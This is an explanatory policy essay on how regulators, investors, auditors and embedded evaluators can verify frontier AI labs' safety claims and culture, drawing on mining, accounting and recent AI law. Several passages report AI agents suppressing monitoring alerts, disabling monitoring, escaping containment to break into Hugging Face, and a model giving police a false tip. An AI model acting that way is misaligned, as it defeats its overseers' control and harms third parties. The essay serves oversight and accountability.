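Specific claims about safety are riskier to make than statements of attitude such as "safety first", because a figure like an injury rate can be checked. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had reported an injury rate that compared well with the industry's. Shareholders alleged that the rate was false. Massey argued, among other things, that its statements were puffery, but in 2012 the judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

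Like California's suit against OpenAI, the two cases give lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements. A lab that says it "takes incidents extremely seriously" is probably safe from a suit, but if it says that staff log every incident within two days, a single incident they forget to log could be cited in a complaint.

The legal risk also makes the specific claim credible. Suppose a false claim about logging would cost a lab $265 million, the same amount as in Massey's case. A careful lab thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its figure is wrong, so publishing has an expected cost of $5.3 million. A careless lab has never checked and would be wrong half the time, so its expected cost is $132.5 million. If publishing brings in $20 million through customers' and investors' trust, only the careful lab will publish. But if investors ignore the figure, the careful lab also saves money by not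 publishing, and investors then can't use its silence to tell it from the careless one.

Damages may be too small to deter a false claim about an unlikely disaster. BP's shareholders accused it of misleading them about the safety reforms it made after Texas City. Investors who had bought shares before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 wanted to recover the whole fall in the share price, saying they would never have bought if they had known the true risk. In 2015 an appeals court refused to let them sue as a group on that theory, because some investors might have bought anyway. They could at most claim what they had overpaid. If a company of Anthropic's size convinced investors that its yearly risk was 0.5 per cent when it was 1 per cent, the imaginary lab's numbers imply that they would overpay by $5 billion, or about 28 cents on an $83 share.

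### What happened when mines had to report

Three months after the explosion at Massey's mine, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform with a section on mine safety. Every SEC-registered company that operates American mines must now list its serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in its annual and quarterly reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the company must also tell investors within four business days.

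The Mine Safety and Health Administration had already published this information on its website when the law required companies to include it in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used this overlap to measure the effect of the filing itself. It compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners didn't have to file, before and after the law.

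The comparison removes changes that affected every mine. Inspectors issue citations when a mine breaks safety rules. If citations fell from 100 to 80 at unregistered companies' mines and from 100 to 71 at registered companies' mines, citations at the registered companies' mines would be 11 per cent lower than they would have been without the law, because 71 is 89 per cent of 80. These levels are invented, but the study did find an 11 per cent reduction in citations. It also found that injuries fell by 13 per cent and output per hour of work by about 0.9 per cent.

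The loss of output makes the result more convincing, because a company that had only improved its paperwork or started hiding injuries would have had no reason to produce less coal. At a mine with 200 workers, 0.9 per cent is roughly the output of two people.

It is surprising that moving public information into annual reports had any effect. One possible explanation is that it saved investors work. The government organised its records by mine, so an investor who wanted a company's total had to find out which mines it owned and add up their figures. The annual report gave her the total. It also put the number in front of directors, analysts and journalists who would never have visited the mine regulator's website, and in a document that the chief executive must certify. Christensen and colleagues found signs that investors responded to the filings even though the facts weren't new.

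The study's timing is a weakness, because the disaster at Massey, a listed company, could have frightened other listed companies into improving without any new rule. Tougher inspections after the explosion are less of a concern, because citations at the famous companies should have gone up if inspectors had concentrated on them. On the whole, the study is the best available evidence that a safety figure in a securities filing can change what a company does.

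A similar rule for AI labs would usually rely on counts made by the managers whose record is at stake. Mining companies only have to report what government inspectors have counted. The inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and issue citations under rules that apply to all of them.

### Skandia and the Danish statements

Some companies have tried voluntarily reporting on their know-how. From 1994 the Swedish insurer Skandia published supplements to its annual reports on what it called intellectual capital. Leif Edvinsson, the executive in charge, grouped the indicators under finance, customers, staff, processes and renewal. The supplements became famous among management writers, but Skandia stopped publishing them within a few years. In 2003 an outside inquiry criticised Skandia's senior managers over their bonuses and company flats. The supplements were unlikely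 to reveal this failure of culture, because those managers chose the indicators.

Denmark's attempt was more systematic. A government project that began in 1998 worked with about a hundred organisations, and officials published guidelines in 2000 and 2003. Each company was to explain how its knowledge helped its customers, what it needed to improve, what it was doing about it and which figures would show progress. When Nielsen, Roslender and Schaper later went back to the companies for *Explaining the demise of the intellectual capital statement in Denmark* (2017), most had given up producing these statements.

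Such reports lapse for several reasons. Each company picks its own figures, so investors can't compare them and soon stop reading. The work depends on a few enthusiasts, and when they leave, the company doesn't have to replace them. A company also has good reason to drop the report after a bad year, when it would be most informative. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report could lapse too, although Delaware would still require a statement to stockholders every two years.

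### OpenAI's turn

The SEC has shown little interest in requiring AI companies to disclose safety records in their filings, as mine operators must. In March 2025 it stopped defending its climate-disclosure rules in court. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on their operations and customers. Those proposals are aimed mainly at the thousands of companies that use AI, and a lab could satisfy them without disclosing how often its agents escape containment. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of all of Regulation S-K to cut immaterial disclosure.

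Investors therefore have only one prospectus from a company devoted to frontier AI, Anthropic's, and nothing from OpenAI to compare it with. OpenAI could already have sent the SEC a confidential draft, because a company does not have to make its filing public until 15 days before it starts marketing its shares. Anthropic gave the minimum notice, publishing its prospectus on 26 October and starting to market its shares on 10 November, the date given on its *Announcements* page. OpenAI's main company has also been a Delaware public benefit corporation since October 2025, so it must give its stockholders the same statement every two years, but need not show it to anyone else.

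OpenAI would have less room than Anthropic to describe its dangers in general terms. Its prospectus would have to cover California's lawsuit, including the 80-odd losses of control that the state says OpenAI has admitted. If the state is right, the Alphabet ruling suggests that OpenAI could mislead investors by warning only that it *might* lose control.

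## What regulators can require an AI lab to show

Regulators can demand documents that investors never see, and can fine a lab that doesn't produce them. California and the European Union already have such laws for the most advanced AI models, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the EU's AI Act. New York's similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the relevant labs follow the EU's rules through a voluntary Code of Practice, whose rules on large-scale risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

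| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Labs with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What a lab writes | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Safety framework, disclosure filings, incident reports | Safety framework, report on each model, incident reports |
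| Who receives it | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Framework | Summaries, where managing the risk requires them |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

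### California makes labs keep their own promises

SB 53 requires a large lab to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the lab's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside testers and the risk that a model will get around human oversight inside the company. The duty to comply is the important one because it makes it illegal in California for a lab to ignore its own framework, which before 2026 had usually meant only breaking a promise. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

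A lab can still change the promises in its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This rule would have helped in 2025, when xAI removed its hacking thresholds without giving a reason. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what labs disclose, so a lab that promises little has few commitments to break.

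A lab can also keep its more ambitious promises outside the framework that the law enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later it dropped the voluntary policy's commitment to pause, which may not have changed anything California could enforce. The state can still penalise a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

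The fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a one-month delay cost a lab $560 million, so a lab that cared only about money wouldn't delay a launch just to avoid the fine.

SB 53 goes further on models that a lab uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses, a large lab must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. However, the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a lab does not have to send a summary for a model that has the same abilities but was trained with too little computing power to meet the definition.

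The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. A *critical safety incident* is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
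- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and almost certainly cost far less than $1 billion, so it was reportable only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to escape and that deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Boone reports a case from California's complaint that is more likely to qualify. In early October, OpenAI said it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If any of them did this by deception, OpenAI may have had to report it. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would not be reportable.

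A lab must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a lab that monitors its models badly can take months to notice an incident and still report it on time.

### New York copies most of it and adds an office

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version, which closely follows SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). For example, the law now classifies developers as large based on their revenue instead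 of their computing costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's RAISE Act differs mainly in who will enforce it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office with rule-making power inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. According to another law firm, Davis Polk, labs will have to file disclosures as well as publish a framework. Under the terms Hochul announced in December, a lab will have 72 hours to report an incident.

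An office that writes rules could make every lab report in the same format, which SB 53 doesn't do. Outsiders could then compare the labs, which they couldn't do with the companies in Denmark's scheme. No lab has had to file anything with New York's office yet, so we don't know whether it will ask for figures on safety practice.

### The EU's regulator sees more than the public does

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A lab that signs the Code can use it to show compliance. One that doesn't, such as Meta, has to find another adequate way to show compliance.

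Several of the Code's requirements bear directly on culture. Before releasing a model, a lab must send the AI Office a detailed case that the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that case would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. The lab must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed its own framework, and list and explain any occasions when it didn't.

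Regulators could use these documents to distinguish between the two imaginary labs described at the beginning. The first lab's report would describe the delay that followed the engineer's warning. The second lab's report might not mention her, because there she only wrote a note. But the Code also requires signatories to keep track of key decisions about risk and give that information to the AI Office on request, so an official who asked about written objections to the launch might find the note.

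The Code's incident rules are also broader than California's. In the earlier example, a lab's agents escape from a test and do $40 million of damage to another company's systems. California's regulators might never learn of this, but under the Code, the lab must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement, send updates at least every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five days start only when the lab knows, but the Code also tells labs to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media.

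In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with labs its "first tool of choice". If discussions fail, it can demand documents, test a model, order a lab to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market or impose a fine (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how labs must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts. A fine of 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

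It is less clear whether these powers apply to the stage at which the accidents of 2026 happened, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned this. The Code covers development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the experts are right, California has a clearer claim than the EU to know what happens inside a lab, although the EU can impose larger fines.

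### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 of the Code commits labs to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. It gives seven examples of signs that a lab is doing so. The Code doesn't explain how to check them, so the second and third columns below are suggestions.

| Sign in the Code | What the AI Office could ask for | Main weakness |
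|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework clearly to staff | Answers from randomly chosen staff about what the framework requires of them | Staff can learn the rules and still ignore them |
| People can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Written objections to recent launches, what became of them, and private interviews with those who objected | Objections that nobody wrote down |
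| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules, reporting lines, and the later careers of people who delayed a launch | Shares in the lab may reward speed whatever the bonus rules say |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to, and understand the framework | Full results by rank and department, with response rates | The lab may run the survey itself, and results for small teams are unreliable |
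| Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the lab acts on reports | The register of reports, with a sample followed from start to finish | A low number can mean few problems or frightened staff |
| The lab tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy and the dated notices | Easy to prove, but shows little about culture |
| The lab doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks | Dismissals and demotions of safety staff, compared with those of other staff | The lab may have a second reason on file |

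This list is better than most labs' own statements about culture because several of its signs concern what happens to people who object. It would work best if officials combined several kinds of evidence, as the Dutch central bank's supervisors do when they examine a board.

It would be hard to punish a lab for failing Measure 8.3, though, because the signs of a good culture it lists are only examples, joined by "and/or". The Code's measure on responsibilities describes a set of arrangements and presumes that a lab with all of them has complied. Measure 8.3 has no such test, so a lab can't be sure it has complied, and a regulator would struggle to prove a failure. The Commission can also fine a lab only for breaking the AI Act, which contains no duty to have a good culture. If officials found that staff were afraid to speak, they would probably have to show that this fear had led the lab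 to assess or manage a risk badly.

No public evidence shows that the AI Office has checked any of the seven signs. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later described questions about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

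Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were more relevant to safety culture. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the labs had changed their safety practices in response. To judge culture, officials would also need to know whether anyone had warned of the incidents beforehand and how managers responded. The Commission hasn't published the full requests, and it may have raised culture in private discussions with the labs.

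Limited staffing is one possible reason for the AI Office to concentrate on other things. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. Interviewing 50 people at each of ten labs would take 500 interviews, twice as many as the expert panel on Boeing conducted in a year.

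### What a lab may black out

California and the EU both let labs withhold information from the public, but they differ in whether readers can see that information has been withheld and whether the regulator gets the full version.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the lab's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law | The lab may leave out what would weaken its safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
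| Describing what is missing | The lab must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits | No such duty |
| Keeping the full version | Five years | At least ten years after release for the main technical documents, and five for incident records |
| Regulator's access | No automatic access | Full framework within five business days of approval, and full model report by the time of release |

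The EU lets a lab redact the model report it sends to the AI Office only where national security laws require it. A lab acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first. The public may get much less, because a lab has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it needn't say what a summary omits.

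In California, a lab that blacks out text must say roughly what kind of information it removed and why, so readers at least know which omissions to question. A lab could reasonably black out two paragraphs on how it detects requests for help with biological weapons, since the details could help an attacker. It would find it much harder to justify blacking out the number of times managers overruled their safety reviewers. Avoiding embarrassment isn't one of the permitted grounds, although the lab could try to call the number a trade secret.

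But SB 53 doesn't require the lab to show those two paragraphs to anyone. The attorney general would have to demand them, for instance by subpoena, before the five years run out. California also exempts the reports that labs send to the Office of Emergency Services from its public records law, so the public gets no redacted version. New York's law follows California's in most respects, but its new office could add rules.

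### Staff who talk to the authorities

A lab's managers and lawyers approve every document it sends to a regulator. Employees can tell the regulator what those documents leave out, if they can do it without losing their jobs.

SB 53 protects *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A red-team tester would qualify, but a product engineer who noticed something odd probably wouldn't. The engineer would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees generally when they report a violation of the law.

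Under SB 53, a covered employee may take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the lab punishes her and she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can also order the lab to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether it would frighten other staff out of reporting.

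Large labs must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The lab must update the employee every month on its investigation and show its directors the concerns and responses every quarter, except for any director accused of wrongdoing. These records would be very good evidence of its safety culture, but the law doesn't require the lab to send them to the state.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows a limit of SB 53's whistleblower protection. They worked on safety, so they may well have been covered employees. But Korbak said the reason he was given concerned his communications with METR, a private evaluator, and private evaluators aren't on the law's list of people an employee may tell. The law could still help if one of the three had also raised a serious danger with a manager and that had contributed to the dismissal. Press reports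 on the dismissals mention no claim under SB 53.

In 2025, the Code's drafters warned of gaps in the EU's legal protection for whistleblowers and recommended a dedicated channel with full rights for those who use it. The AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. The EU's whistleblower directive protects more groups of people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It is less certain how much the directive could help a researcher fired by an American lab in San Francisco.

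Nobody outside these agencies knows how many people have made disclosures. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about covered employees' disclosures.

### What the documents have revealed so far

Critics can fairly object that these laws reward paperwork. Boeing's safety procedures looked sound on paper. METR (2025) has published a template for a framework that follows the Code, which includes a heading for promoting a healthy risk culture. A lab could write a good page under that heading without changing anything else it does.

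The incident reports have not yet given the public any reason to reject the objection. The California Office of Emergency Services' page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel through which labs submit their reports. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists nothing filed yet. The summary will combine reports from all the labs, so it won't show which of them had the incidents.

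The documents that labs must publish have been more useful. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Whichever side was right, outsiders could make a specific accusation because they had both the framework and the report on the model.

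California's later case against OpenAI is the best test so far of what documents leave out. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of them. No court has tested the figures. Some of the difference may be innocent, since a lab may still be checking an incident when it publishes its list.

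California learned this through an investigation, and its suit doesn't rely on SB 53's penalties. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). To prove that, it will need to show what people inside OpenAI knew.

Events in Europe have been similar. The AI Act's reporting duty led OpenAI to notify the EU of the Hugging Face break-in, Euractiv reported. But the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. If the Commission opens one into Anthropic, investors may read about it in the company's first annual report.

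The objection is therefore right about documents that nobody checks. The more useful evidence has come from people who compared a lab's documents with something else, such as the features of a new model or the answers to a subpoena. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories similarly complain that the most demanding duties rest on labs' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

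### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but its members have proposed several. Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A lab that filed a report 60 days late could be fined up to $15 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

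Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive.

| Proposal | What it would change |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Adds the regulator and its power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
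| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a lab releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside labs, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast abilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would give a regulator more power to get answers than any fine, because the lab couldn't earn money from the model until it had answered. It would do less to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by models that were still experimental.

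Government evaluators could see what happens at that stage. The nearest precedent is nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every commercial plant. They can walk around the site, read the logs and talk to operators on an ordinary day. An evaluator at the lab where the engineer only wrote a note might read it before the launch, ask her manager about it and watch what he did. No document a lab now has to file would reliably show this.

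To learn much, government evaluators would need the legal power to attend launch meetings, read internal messages and speak to staff without a manager present. They might also grow too friendly with the people they were watching, which is why the nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. The government would also have to compete with the labs to hire them, in a job market that the drafters of the EU Code called extremely tight. But they would have an advantage over private evaluators, who work inside a lab on terms it has accepted, because the lab couldn't remove them for finding something awkward.

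Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in about July 2028, after the labs had replaced their main models several times.

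## What auditors and embedded evaluators can verify

Until Congress puts government evaluators inside AI labs, most outsiders who check a lab's claims from within will be private. Accountants already form a view of the culture at every large listed company, but only as far as it affects the accounts. They could also attest to narrow claims about safety practice. Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside a lab, can examine safety culture more directly because they can read internal records and talk to staff. So far, the labs have largely decided which records and staff these evaluators can access and how much of the evidence becomes public.

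### What a financial auditor already checks

Most listed American companies organise their financial controls around a framework from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations. The framework starts with the *control environment*, meaning the values, reporting lines and discipline that determine whether people take the controls seriously. Accountants call the leaders' contribution to this "tone at the top".

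US audit standards require the auditor of a large listed company to assess its control environment. This means judging whether the managers' style promotes reliable financial reporting, whether people understand the ethical values expected of them, and whether the board or its audit committee carries out its oversight duties. The auditor might ask the company's accountants, one at a time, whether anyone had pressed them to record a sale early. She could then read the audit committee's minutes and check who can change an entry after the books close. If she finds that senior managers committed fraud, even a small one, she treats it as a sign of a *material weakness*, a gap in the controls that could let a material error through. The company has to disclose any material weakness.

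So auditors do form professional opinions on something as soft as integrity every year. But the standards limit the opinion to control over financial reporting, which can leave out serious misconduct, as it did at the American bank Wells Fargo. Between 2011 and 2015, its staff opened perhaps two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for, mainly to meet sales targets. KPMG, the bank's auditor, approved its financial controls each year. KPMG later told senators that it had known of some of the misconduct, but that the sales practices did not involve key controls over financial reporting. This was reasonable as accounting. The accounts were materially right despite the terrible culture, because the bank at first refunded only about $2.6 million in fees and its yearly profit was about $23 billion.

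An auditor at an AI lab would be in the same position. She would have to act if she learned that a manager had pressed an accountant to hide a computing bill, but if the manager had pressed a red-team tester to withdraw an objection, she would have no duty to pursue it unless it affected the accounts, for instance through a likely lawsuit. Anthropic's investors will probably wait until early 2028 even for an auditor's opinion on its financial controls, because SEC rules have long exempted newly listed companies from providing one until their second annual report.

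### Signing a claim that isn't about money

Accountants also check claims about matters such as carbon emissions and data security. The main international standard for this work is ISAE 3000, and American accountants have similar rules. Under ISAE 3000, an *assurance engagement* needs a party responsible for the subject, users who will rely on the result, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a written conclusion. Criteria are suitable only if, among other things, they are neutral, leave out nothing important and would lead different auditors to reasonably similar results.

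An auditor can offer two levels of confidence. *Reasonable assurance* requires her to collect enough evidence to write that, in her opinion, the claim is correct. *Limited assurance* requires less work, and she writes only that nothing came to her attention to suggest the claim is wrong.

Suppose a lab asks her to sign two claims.

| What she needs | "We reported every serious incident within 15 days" | "We have a strong safety culture" |
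|---|---|---|
| A responsible party | The lab | The lab |
| Criteria | A definition of "serious", a starting point for the 15 days, and a list of whom the lab must tell | No agreed meaning of "strong" and no pass mark |
| Evidence | Incident log, transcripts, dated notices | Surveys, interviews and past decisions, which two auditors could read differently |
| What would prove the claim false | One late notice | Nothing in particular |
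| Can she sign? | Yes, once the lab has defined its terms | No |

If the log lists 40 serious incidents, the auditor can check the claim about reporting by comparing all 40 with the dated notices. A single notice sent after day 15 makes the claim false. Establishing that the log is complete is much harder, because she has to go through the raw alerts from the lab's monitoring software and check whether any serious incident is missing from the log.

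Suppose the auditor checks 300 of 30,000 alerts at random and finds no missing incident. By the earlier arithmetic for clean records, up to 1 per cent of all the alerts, or 300, could still correspond to unlogged incidents. She would do better to examine the most severe alerts and ask outsiders who have complained to the lab. Even then, she may be willing to sign only a narrower claim about incidents the lab *detected*.

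An auditor can't verify the claim about culture because it lacks suitable criteria, and more evidence wouldn't fix that. A lab could supply its own criteria, for example by defining a strong safety culture as an average of at least 5.5 out of 7 in a staff survey. The auditor could confirm the average, but she would also have to judge whether the definition was neutral and complete. It isn't neutral, because the lab chose the pass mark, and it isn't complete, because staff can rate their managers highly while everyone tolerates the same hazard. She can honestly sign only a claim about the survey that doesn't mention culture.

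A lab that wants an auditor to sign off on its culture therefore has to turn parts of that culture into claims about practice. For example, it could claim that a named manager answered every written safety objection before the relevant launch. That claim would be false at the imaginary lab where the engineer only wrote a note, and an auditor who found the note could prove it.

### A proposal for auditing the whole lab

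Accountants would need a lot of help to judge whether an incident was serious or a test was any good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new profession for this purpose. Its members would check AI labs' safety and security claims and judge whether the labs follow their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal covers misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction.

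The proposal is relevant to culture because auditors would examine the organisation as well as its models, including how a lab uses its models internally and how it makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues say this could require access to training processes, the insides of models, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff for interviews. How much access an auditor needs depends on the scope of the audit and on which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit is meant to reach.

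| Level | Access and reliance on the lab | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information that the lab provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the lab's statements | Risks across the whole company |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust; not yet feasible | The same, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Can detect deception by the lab; not yet feasible | That the lab has not deceived the auditor about anything material |

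An AAL-1 auditor who tested the model might find the odd behaviour described in the engineer's note, but would probably never hear that anyone had warned about it. At AAL-2, she might find the note in the launch records or learn of it in an interview. If managers had deleted the note and told the engineer to keep quiet, the auditor would need AAL-4 to be sure of finding out.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced labs. Since a lab's products change much faster than its habits, they suggest periodic deep reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after launches and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of daily changes. A conclusion would lapse once its main assumptions no longer held. That would avoid some of the delay in the Boeing review, which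 appeared years after the crashes that prompted it.

The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw accreditation from an auditor who was too lenient with a lab. The proposal warrants some caution because the paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now do this kind of work and would gain from more of it. But they are also among the few people who know from experience what labs refuse to show. The levels of assurance don't define a "strong" safety culture, so even an auditor with perfect access would need criteria for judging one.

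### From the September pledges to signed agreements

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to give a team of embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

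Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much looser than Altman's because a lab can have a partner without giving it a desk, a login or permission to talk to anyone. OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that plausible but notes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

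Ten days after Altman's pledge, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI had not named a partner or set terms of access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test and investigate AI models, and Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model.

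Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a deal with the consulting company in September, and the METR team had begun work by mid-October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

| Evaluator | Team and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Its own findings, with redactions |
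| Accenture at Anthropic | Led by Faculty, its AI business, as part of a five-year investment | Comparable to an employee's, on Anthropic's description of embedded evaluators | No agreed standard |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
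| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | One report, with nothing on unreleased models |

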